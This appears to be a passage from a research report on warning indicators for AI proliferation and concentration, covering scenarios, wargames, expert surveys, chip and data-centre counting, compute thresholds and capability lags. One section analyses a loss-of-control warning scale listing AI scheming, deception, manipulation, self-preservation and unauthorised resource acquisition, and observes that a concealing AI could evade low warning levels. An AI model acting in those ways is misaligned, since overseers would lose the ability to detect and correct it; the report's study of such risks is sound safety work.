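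An earlier forecast, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also misjudged proliferation when it predicted that open models would fade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions and finds only this one clearly wrong. Both AI forecasts underestimated how closely followers would keep up, whereas Cold War forecasters usually expected the bomb to spread faster than it did. Two forecasts led by former OpenAI researchers are too few to establish a general bias.

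### Scenarios written for governments

Governments usually want to plan for several possible futures. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) describes a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, run by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part.

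The organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two degrees of human control over AI and three arrangements of frontier developers into 30 possible futures, and developed five of them. They favoured extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them, so their choice is weak evidence of which futures are likely.

The three arrangements were many similar developers, one leading project each in the United States and China, and a single actor with an unassailable lead. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list developments that would push the world towards one arrangement or another, and most of them would make good candidate indicators:

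- **Towards more holders, closer together:** companies publish weights, thieves steal them, rivals distil from models they can access, governments enforce competition law, and chips and talent are easy to get.
- **Towards fewer holders, further apart:** governments merge companies or restrict chips, leaders tighten security or sabotage rivals, and one project automates AI research and makes decades of progress in months.

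The scale combines the number of developers with the distance between them, so a world with ten developers, one of them two years ahead, fits none of the three arrangements. Some events can also lead to both wider spread and tighter state control. In *AI 2027*, the theft of OpenBrain's weights in February gives China a frontier model, but it also leads the White House to put military and intelligence staff on the company's security team by March.

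Like Pilz and colleagues, Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect AI below the frontier to spread widely in every scenario, so they give little reason to treat that spread as a warning sign.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* gives each of its five scenarios two endings, and comparing them can help identify more useful warning signs. In one scenario, AI progress slows and cheap open models flourish. One ending is fairly benign, but in the other, an open-weight company matches the leader's breakthrough after four months, outsiders remove its model's safeguards without making the model any worse, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Open models are popular in both endings, so their popularity is a poor warning sign. Only in the bad ending does someone remove the safeguards from a highly capable model, and researchers could watch for this by trying to remove the safeguards from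 each new release themselves.

### What crisis games can show

In a crisis game, players act as governments or companies and make decisions as events unfold. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they and other facilitators ran over four years. In these games, races between developers repeatedly made the world less stable. International cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and the interests of companies and states were hard to reconcile.

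These results come from facilitators' experience, and all 43 games shared a basic design. If the rules reward speed, players will race, and repeating the game adds little new evidence. Even under the same rules, 43 games are too few to rule out rare events. An event that occurred in none of them could still occur in about 7% of future games.

A more controlled kind of game can test how players respond to a particular piece of information. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls these analytic games and distinguishes them from games meant for teaching or exploration. The organisers control the variables and run the game many times to test a specific hypothesis.

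*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a series of crisis games between nuclear powers, run as a randomised trial in early 2023. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and the organisers varied what the players knew about the rival's use of AI. The level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategies. The trial could easily have missed a small effect because the number of games was modest, and experienced officials might react differently now that AI is much more capable. But if the result holds, a government could receive a correct warning about a rival's AI and not change its strategy.

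Organisers could test AI indicators in the same way. They might tell half the groups that a rival is moving its data centres underground, say nothing to the other half, and count how many in each half prepare to sabotage the rival. This would show how dangerous a false alarm might be. The game could not measure the indicator's diagnostic value, which depends on how often governments with a secret project move their data centres underground compared with governments without one, because the organisers decide when the sign appears.

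CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* says that games cannot predict the future but can highlight tradeoffs and let analysts examine how people decide. It also reports that a typical analytic game for the American government costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, which helps explain why organisers seldom repeat one often enough for statistical analysis.

### Warning levels for loss of control

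The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises about AI escaping human control and found that participants had a poor grasp of the consequences. Its indicators and warning scale are meant to give technical staff and officials a common way to discuss the risk. The seven indicators are all kinds of AI behaviour:

- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to obey.
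- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable users or the people who operate the system.
- **Deception:** systematically giving people false beliefs.
- **Self-preserving behaviour:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, data or human help beyond what the system is allowed.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing the wrong goal in a situation that training did not cover.
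- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually losing good behaviour over successive rounds of deployment.

Indications of these behaviours then determine a warning level from 0 to 5. The right-hand column below is an assessment of what each level really measures:

| Level | Condition | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No indicator observed anywhere | Lack of evidence |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests | Where people have seen it |
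| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator | Amount of evidence |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern | Amount and consistency of evidence |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm | A mixture of evidence and danger |
| 5 | Control has fundamentally failed and corrections do not work | Danger |

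The lower levels of the scale thus measure evidence, which depends heavily on how hard people look, while the upper levels measure danger. A few more laboratory studies of deception could raise the level from 1 to 2 with no change in any AI system. A company that reviews a million conversations and reports five incidents will look worse than one that reviews none.

The most worrying system might also score low. An AI that was good at hiding its aims would cause few visible incidents until it was ready to act, so the level could stay at 1 or 2 and then jump to 5. Level 4 includes strategic concealment, but observers will find evidence of concealment only when it has partly failed. Conversely, a harmless form of flattery could become widespread enough to reach level 4.

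Because all seven behaviours have already appeared in real use, levels 0 and 1 are of little help in describing AI as a whole, though they could still describe a single new model. The scale would be more informative if it reported both the rate of incidents per conversation reviewed and the harm the system could have done in each incident. Using a rate would stop a company from appearing safer by reviewing fewer conversations.

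A scale for the spread of AI would have the same weakness if it counted confirmed thefts of model weights. The count would miss thefts by anyone skilled enough to avoid detection, and it may rise when a company improves its monitoring, even though the company's security is getting better.

### What experts expect

Surveys can show how worried experts are about each danger. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to assess 24 risks. They ran three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers.

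The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations took no further measures. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Four of the risks bear closely on who holds AI:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no further measures | Chance with practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
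| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts rated the main danger of spread (weapons and cyberattacks) and the main danger of concentration (centralisation of power) almost equally, and the margins of error overlap widely. The survey therefore doesn't settle whether spread or concentration is worse, which suggests that a warning system should track movement towards both.

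The experts expected practical measures to reduce the risk from competition by more than half, but the risk from centralisation by only about 40%. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with higher starting values have more room to fall, but centralisation started slightly higher, so this cannot explain the difference. The experts may think racing is easier to prevent than concentrated power, although they may also have had different measures in mind.

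The percentages are less reliable, as Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The two thresholds are also very different, since a severe cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. In forecasting tournaments that asked about 800 million deaths, forecasters put the chance by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%. The 18 percentages cannot be added together, because one disaster could count under several headings.

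For an analyst using indicators, such a survey can at best supply a starting probability, not the diagnostic value of any sign.

Forecasts whose questions have resolved are a better test of skill. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a public survey of predictions for that year, and the AI Futures Project reports two of the results. Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. They expected the best score to reach 88% by the end of 2025, and it reached 81%. They also underestimated how much AI companies would earn, predicting only about half the actual amount.

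The annual State of AI Report has a longer record, with 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, of which it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The editors grade themselves, and a 48% success rate could be excellent or poor depending on how bold the predictions were. Forecasters who attach a probability to each prediction avoid this ambiguity, but few have a comparable record on questions about the configuration, such as when a second developer will match the leader.

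### Six AI indicators on a nuclear grid

The selection method that Nelson and Kvaratskhelia used for a nuclear missile can produce such questions. The example below applies it to AI, and all its scores and probabilities are invented.

One driver is how far the leading developer is ahead of its nearest rival. A lead of nine months or more counts as wide. The other driver is access to a named dangerous capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Access counts as widespread if anyone can download a model with that capability.

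| | Tightly held | Widely spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow lead** | Closed race: rivals may cut corners on safety or sabotage each other | Open field: criminals may get the capability before defences are ready |
| **Wide lead** | Lone leader: one holder may dominate, or rivals may strike first | Leader and crowd: misuse is easy and one holder may dominate, but its better models may help defenders |

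The six candidate indicators come mostly from the scenarios above. Necessity and constraint power are scored from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and each score is the indicator's highest in any of the four configurations. The percentages are the chance of seeing each indicator within two years in each configuration.

| Indicator | Necessity | Constraint power | Closed race | Open field | Lone leader | Leader and crowd |
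|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre opens with twice the power of today's largest | 2 | 3 | 95% | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| The leader withholds its best model from the public for six months | 1 | 2 | 50% | 30% | 70% | 60% |
| A government takes over or merges its frontier developers | 1 | 3 | 20% | 4% | 30% | 10% |
| A company or government confirms a theft of frontier weights | 1 | 3 | 10% | 20% | 3% | 12% |
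| A downloadable model matches the best closed model within three months | 2 | 3 | 5% | 60% | 1% | 4% |
| No rival matches the leader's best model within nine months | 3 | 2 | 3% | 2% | 90% | 85% |

Under the nuclear method, an indicator's weight is the higher of its two scores, so five of the six get the top weight of 3, even though they differ greatly in what they reveal.

Suppose that each of the four configurations starts with a probability of 25%. Observing the giant data centre leaves all four between 24% and 26%. The data centre matters a great deal for what AI can do, but it is expected in any case, like China's thousandth warhead. Observing a withheld model raises the probability of Lone leader only to 33%.

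A downloadable model that quickly matches the best closed one raises the probability of Open field to 86%, which makes it the most informative of the six indicators. If no rival matches the leader for nine months, the lead is almost certainly wide, but Lone leader (50%) and Leader and crowd (47%) remain almost equally likely. A government takeover is more informative about access, since it puts the probability of a tightly held configuration at 78%.

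Indicators that separate different drivers work well together. If no rival catches up and a government takes over the leading company, the probability of the Lone leader configuration rises to 75%. This assumes the two signs are independent within each configuration. In practice, a company's large lead may make a government more likely to take it over, in which case the true probability is lower.

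A confirmed theft suggests wide access, giving the two widely spread configurations a combined probability of 71%. The absence of one is very weak evidence and leaves no configuration above 27%, because even in the Open field a confirmed theft has only a 20% chance.

In the example, the two most informative indicators are lagging ones, and one of them takes nine months to confirm. Better numbers probably wouldn't fix this. Observers can see a data centre years in advance, but seeing one barely helps them tell the configurations apart. A government takeover is a useful compromise as an indicator, because it may happen before a wide lead shows up in test results.

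### How far the nuclear analogy carries

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that most uses of the analogy do not depend on close similarity between the technologies, although critics often object that the two are too different. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failures such as the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and use bold past proposals to get new ones considered.

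By that standard, the selection method is reasonable to borrow. It requires analysts to name their drivers, state thresholds and ask in which futures a sign would appear, all of which they can do even if AI is unlike nuclear weapons. The nuclear indicators themselves are harder to borrow because the most important structural ones count weapons or the means of destroying them.

Several works in the review propose counting chips instead, as inspectors count uranium and plutonium. Hatz reports that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Mauricio Baker, in one of the more optimistic works, argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods early. Such verification would help most with the data-centre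 indicator, the least informative of the six.

Nuclear history may be more useful on secrecy. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even an AI project with the same level of security would leak its key ideas and have rivals close behind. This is a reason to give the wide-lead configurations less than half of the starting probability. But Ord's conclusion rests largely on one project in one war, and Hatz notes that researchers in this field acknowledge the problem of generalising from a single case.

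Hatz's review cannot show that the nuclear analogy is better than others, such as aviation or epidemics. It included only works that drew on the nuclear domain and made recommendations for AI, so it probably excluded work by researchers who had rejected the comparison as unhelpful.

Hatz also suggests that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can study it. A grid can go out of date in the same way. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia could choose drivers in the mid-2020s for a missile due in 2034 because submarines and alliances change slowly, but *AI 2027* was wrong about the American lead within a year of publication. Analysts who build a grid for AI should expect to replace it about once a year and keep the old forecasts so they can still score them.

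## Counting chips and data centres, and why AI has no arsenal to count

Chips and data centres are the nearest thing AI has to a nuclear arsenal. Researchers can now estimate fairly well how many chips there are and who owns most of them. It is much harder to work out from those numbers what the owners can do.

### What makes nuclear holdings countable

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, measures nuclear material in significant quantities. The agency defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The figures allow for processing losses, so they are somewhat higher than the amount in a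 finished weapon. The Nagasaki bomb, for example, contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

The IAEA also sets a detection time, the longest that may pass between the diversion of material and its discovery. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, this roughly matches the time a state would need to turn the material into weapon components, assuming it had already built the facilities and tested everything else. A state could do this with plutonium metal in little more than a week, but would first need months to enrich low-enriched uranium further. The agency therefore aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within a month and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

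Nuclear inspectors concentrate on fissile material because the last steps of building a weapon are hard to detect. Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, whereas enriching uranium or extracting plutonium requires large plants or produces detectable emissions.

Arms control treaties count weapons too, but by agreed rules. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count the warheads on it. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, and warheads in storage did not count. The treaty total was therefore well below either country's full arsenal, but both governments knew what it left out.

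Without inspections, the counts have sometimes been badly wrong. In June 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, analysts with new satellite photographs had lowered the estimate to 10 to 25, much closer to the true total of four. This ended the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead that John F. Kennedy had campaigned on in 1960. Better photographs could correct the mistake because a launcher is large and stays where it is.

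Stored warheads are easier to hide. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister said that the Soviet stockpile had peaked at about 45,000 warheads, roughly 12,000 more than Western analysts had generally believed. Inspectors also struggle to detect sites that a government never declares, which is why they largely missed Iraq's programme before 1991. In 2024 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states was in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 61 others that had also accepted its broader inspections, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

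Even declared material is hard to measure exactly. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

### How researchers count chips

Researchers usually measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they convert a chip by dividing its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Counting chips without converting them would be misleading. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of its TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but that their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster.

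No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI works from financial reports and analysts' estimates. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which would need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Growth shows some signs of slowing further, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. An analyst needs this baseline because if a country's chip purchases doubled in a year, they would still be growing more slowly than the market.

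Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The locations of AI chips are less well known than their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips (78%) to an owner, but had identified the buildings that house only 15% of them. Epoch had looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more.

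Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch attributes about 1.1 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That would be only 5% of the total, but more than enough for several large data centres.

Estimates of smuggling are much rougher. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Smuggling makes the national totals wrong, because chips recorded as sold to Malaysia, for example, may be running in China. It does not affect the world total, since Nvidia still records the original sale.

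### Reading a data centre from above

Satellite images provide an independent check on what companies say they are building, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues. Epoch's work on a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how researchers do this.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 170 megawatts for computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre needs cooling equipment in proportion to its power. The researchers identify the cooling equipment in the images and model how much power it could support. They then estimate the site's compute from the efficiency of the chips that Huawei probably installed and the reported share of racks in use, about 76%.

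The images also show when each building started operating. In March 2026 one building had its cooling towers but no water vapour above them, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch did not count it as fully operational. By May the images showed cars outside and coloured streaks where fans were turning. Epoch's estimate for the whole site rose from 19,000 H100-equivalents in March to 81,000 in August.

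Construction is a useful leading indicator for sites of this kind. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, about 20 months before the first building opened. Operating capacity later quadrupled in five months, but both buildings that opened in that time had been visible under construction since February 2025. Someone who tracked only operating capacity might have suspected a crash programme.

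Estimates based on power use can be wrong if the analyst misidentifies the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 170 megawatts would supply about 131,000 of them. Epoch's figure for Horinger is much lower because Huawei's chips use more power for the same work. An analyst who measured the power correctly but assumed Nvidia chips would overestimate the site's computing capacity by about 60%.

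Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest. That implies Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

The gap in chip production is wider still. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. This memory supplies data to AI chips at high speed, and Chinese companies have struggled to make it. Nvidia also gets more computing out of each gigabyte, and Epoch expects that advantage to grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives an overall gap in computing power of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. An observer who tracked only memory would think Huawei had closed most of the gap, when it had closed only about half.

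### Which changes would stand out

New records for the largest data centre are normal. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a site three times as large as last year's biggest is roughly on trend.

A site with the cooling and power for 10,000 or more H100-equivalents, but no known owner or customer, would be more informative. It would be unusual because commercial builders usually want customers and investors to know about their data centres, and they need permits and grid connections.

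A site that draws a lot of power around the clock would still need checking, because it might not be an AI data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten note that American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts, and that smelters and paper mills also run around the clock. Cooling towers help narrow the search. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. But the United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so even 3% would produce well over 100,000 false alarms. Analysts would have to look for arrays of towers, then find out who was paying for the electricity.

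A jump in China's domestic chip output would also matter, but it would have to be enormous to change the balance soon. Even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Three million imported Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. For the next few years, a large change in imports would be a stronger sign than any plausible change in Chinese production.

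Smuggled memory could also raise domestic output. Epoch calculates that if Huawei obtained ten times its entire domestic memory supply through smuggling in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. But that would be eleven times what it could otherwise make. Customs seizures of memory may therefore deserve as much attention as seizures of finished chips.

Market share is a poor measure of chip output. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that analysts expect Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market to fall from 66% in 2024 to roughly 8% in the coming years, partly because of American restrictions and partly because Beijing wants companies to buy Chinese chips. If Nvidia leaves the market, Chinese suppliers' share will rise even if they make no more chips.

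### Why the count does not give capability

A warhead's capability stays roughly the same after it is built, but a chip can do more useful work each year because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year.

Suppose that Horinger never gets another chip. Compare the work it could do after t years with what Colossus 2 can do today, holding the quality of the work fixed:

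relative output = 0.07 × 13^t

After one year, a site with 7% of the largest site's capacity could serve 91% as much work of today's quality as the largest site can now. It could serve the same amount after about twelve and a half months.

This calculation assumes that cost fell only because less compute was needed. Some of the fall probably comes from cheaper chips and from competition between sellers, neither of which helps a site whose chips are already installed. If the compute needed fell only threefold a year, Horinger would take nearly two and a half years. The rate also depends on the task. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

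Huawei would also need the more efficient models. The estimate concerns the cost of running models, so it does not show how soon Horinger could train one. Colossus 2 would benefit from the same improvements and stay far ahead (the performance effect). The 7% is therefore still useful for judging which country leads, but it goes out of date within a year or so as a guide to a fixed capability, such as help with cyberattacks.

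The standard unit of computing capacity leaves out memory and how quickly chips communicate. Epoch AI has a newer index that includes both. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in the standard unit grew 2.6-fold.

The company that owns chips is also not always the one using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some leading developers mainly rent compute, which Epoch AI credits to the cloud company in its ownership data. For example, SpaceX's AI division owns the Colossus 1 data centre, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a rival developer, as the user. A photograph of the building would not show which company was using it. Cross-border rentals are even harder to track, and ChinaTalk argues that American officials cannot know how China uses compute unless they require something like customer identity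 checks.

Tenants can also change what they use the chips for. Chips used to run a model for customers can usually train a new one instead, with little change to the building. This is a problem even under an arms control agreement that works. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China put nearly all their chips in data centres that both can inspect, and keep building more. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that a critic, Tom Davidson, called the extra compute "dry tinder" because governments could quickly redirect it to AI research if the agreement broke down. Two countries could therefore be weeks away from a race even if their stocks of chips were equal and fully inspected.

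A state could also gain capability without more chips by copying another developer's model weights. A model with a trillion parameters fits on a portable drive. The recipient's chips limit how many copies it can run at once, but each copy is as capable as the original. A chip count can therefore help estimate how much AI work a state could do, but not the quality of that work.

AI also has no equivalent of a nuclear test. After the first Soviet explosion in 1949, British and American aircraft collected radioactive samples within days and weeks, according to the Modern War Institute, and this settled whether the Soviet Union could build a bomb. A data centre gives off much the same heat whether the model it is training turns out to be mediocre or dangerous.

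### Compute thresholds

Governments and researchers have tried to set something like a significant quantity for AI by using a compute threshold, usually the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the developer to notify the authorities.

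Proposals for international agreements differ widely on how much computation to allow in training. Of four that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one would forbid training above 10²⁴ operations, one above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁷. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. There is no comparable disagreement over the IAEA's figure for plutonium, which is 8 kilograms.

The choice determines how large a secret site would have to be. The table shows how long a cluster would take to reach each limit if its H100s ran at 40% of their top speed, a realistic rate for a large training run:

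| Limit on operations | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years | 10 months |

These times play the same role as the IAEA's conversion times. To enforce a limit of 10²⁵, inspectors would have to find a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips within a month of its starting work. With a limit of 10²⁷, they could ignore that cluster, but they would have to accept any model trained with less compute than the limit, and such models will improve each year as algorithms do.

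### Whether a secret project could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. A site with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large, distinctive cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

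The figure of 10,000 rests mainly on one computer program that recognises data centres in satellite images. In a small sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Its success with known data centres is weak evidence that it would find disguised ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents when a state is actively concealing them, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Intelligence agencies, however, may have better methods than the public ones.

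A state trying to hide a data centre could generate its own power so that grid records showed nothing unusual. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s. The state could also build underground or inside an ordinary factory. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) find that building on the seabed would be much harder than either. Large training runs need constant hands-on repairs, so observers would be more likely to notice an underwater site while crews were building or servicing it than while it was running.

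Construction can expose other hidden sites too. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a data centre that satellites had missed. Chip production is easier to monitor than data centres. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines, so Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today. Monitoring these few suppliers is probably the best AI equivalent of monitoring uranium enrichment, but it would reveal little about the millions of chips already sold.

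A developer might try to avoid having a large site by linking many small ones over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines this threat to MIRI's proposed treaty, which would require the registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. In its simulations, adding a memory limit nearly doubled the cost of cheating and required five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and any technician might reveal the project. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a project could stay secret.

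This is plausible under the treaty, which would also locate most chips at the start, protect whistleblowers and allow surprise inspections. No such treaty exists, so observers would have to rely on satellites, sales records and informants, and the project would probably be much harder to discover.

The AI Futures Project makes a similar assumption when it estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Epoch has traced only 78% to an owner, but governments could demand the manufacturers' customer records. A reader in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, if China began a year before the agreement. The range is an 80% interval, and the project acknowledges substantial uncertainty.

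A small percentage can still be a large project, as with the plutonium plant. The median estimate for the secret project was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. That is more than Colossus 2 has today, because the scenario sets the agreement a few years ahead, when the world will have many more chips. The AI Futures Project thinks such a project would still need over a decade to reach a decisive advantage, since everyone else would have so much more compute. But it could run a very large number of copies of any model whose weights it obtained.

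The estimate also sets a high standard of proof by requiring unambiguous evidence. Missing shipments, a disguised power plant and a few researchers who have stopped publishing would justify a closer look, even though they would not meet that standard.

People usually answer worries about hidden projects by pointing out that the largest training runs remain visible. This is a good argument at present, because a site like Colossus 2 is more than a hundred times as large as the smallest site that satellites can reliably identify, and followers cannot yet train a frontier model with 1% of the leader's chips. Watching for large construction projects is therefore a good way to tell whether a new competitor is about to join the leaders.

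The argument is much weaker for capabilities that already exist, as Toner's point about chip controls suggests. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, a training run that would fill Colossus 2 today will fit into a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents in a little over four years. Satellites may still find every new record-size data centre by then, but a state or company that wanted only today's most dangerous capabilities would no longer need a site that large.

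## Measuring how capability spreads and whether a leader is pulling away

Researchers can use chip counts to estimate the limits of what a developer could build. To measure how capable its existing models are, they give those models and a rival's the same tasks, compare the scores, and convert the difference into months. This capability lag is probably the most quoted measure of AI proliferation. Estimates made in 2026 range from just over one month to eight months, partly because researchers were answering different questions.

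### How to compute a lag

The simplest method is the one used by yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*:

lag = D − T

where D is the date the follower released its model and T is the earliest date on which any leading model had scored at least as high.

For example, Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. It scores 152.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale. In Epoch AI's data, the first model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so GLM-5.2 lagged by about seven months.

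This ignores the margin of error in each score. Epoch AI therefore resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open-weight model as caught up if that model beats the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. This rule gives the average lag of four months for January to May 2026. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate raises the average to six months.

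The same data can support a third figure. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so it would take the leaders about seven months to gain 8 points. All three figures are defensible, but an observer who switches between rules could mistake the resulting change for a real shift.

These lags measure how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. For someone preparing defences, it is more useful to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates both figures following the Chinese company Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, but on the existing trend, Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027,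 11 months after that model's limited release.

Such forecasts depend heavily on which index is used. On the index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. If the trends on that index continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, whereas on Epoch's index they never would.

### The newest estimates

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of Chinese models. In May, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as an American model from December 2025 in general capability and one from February 2026 in cyber capability.

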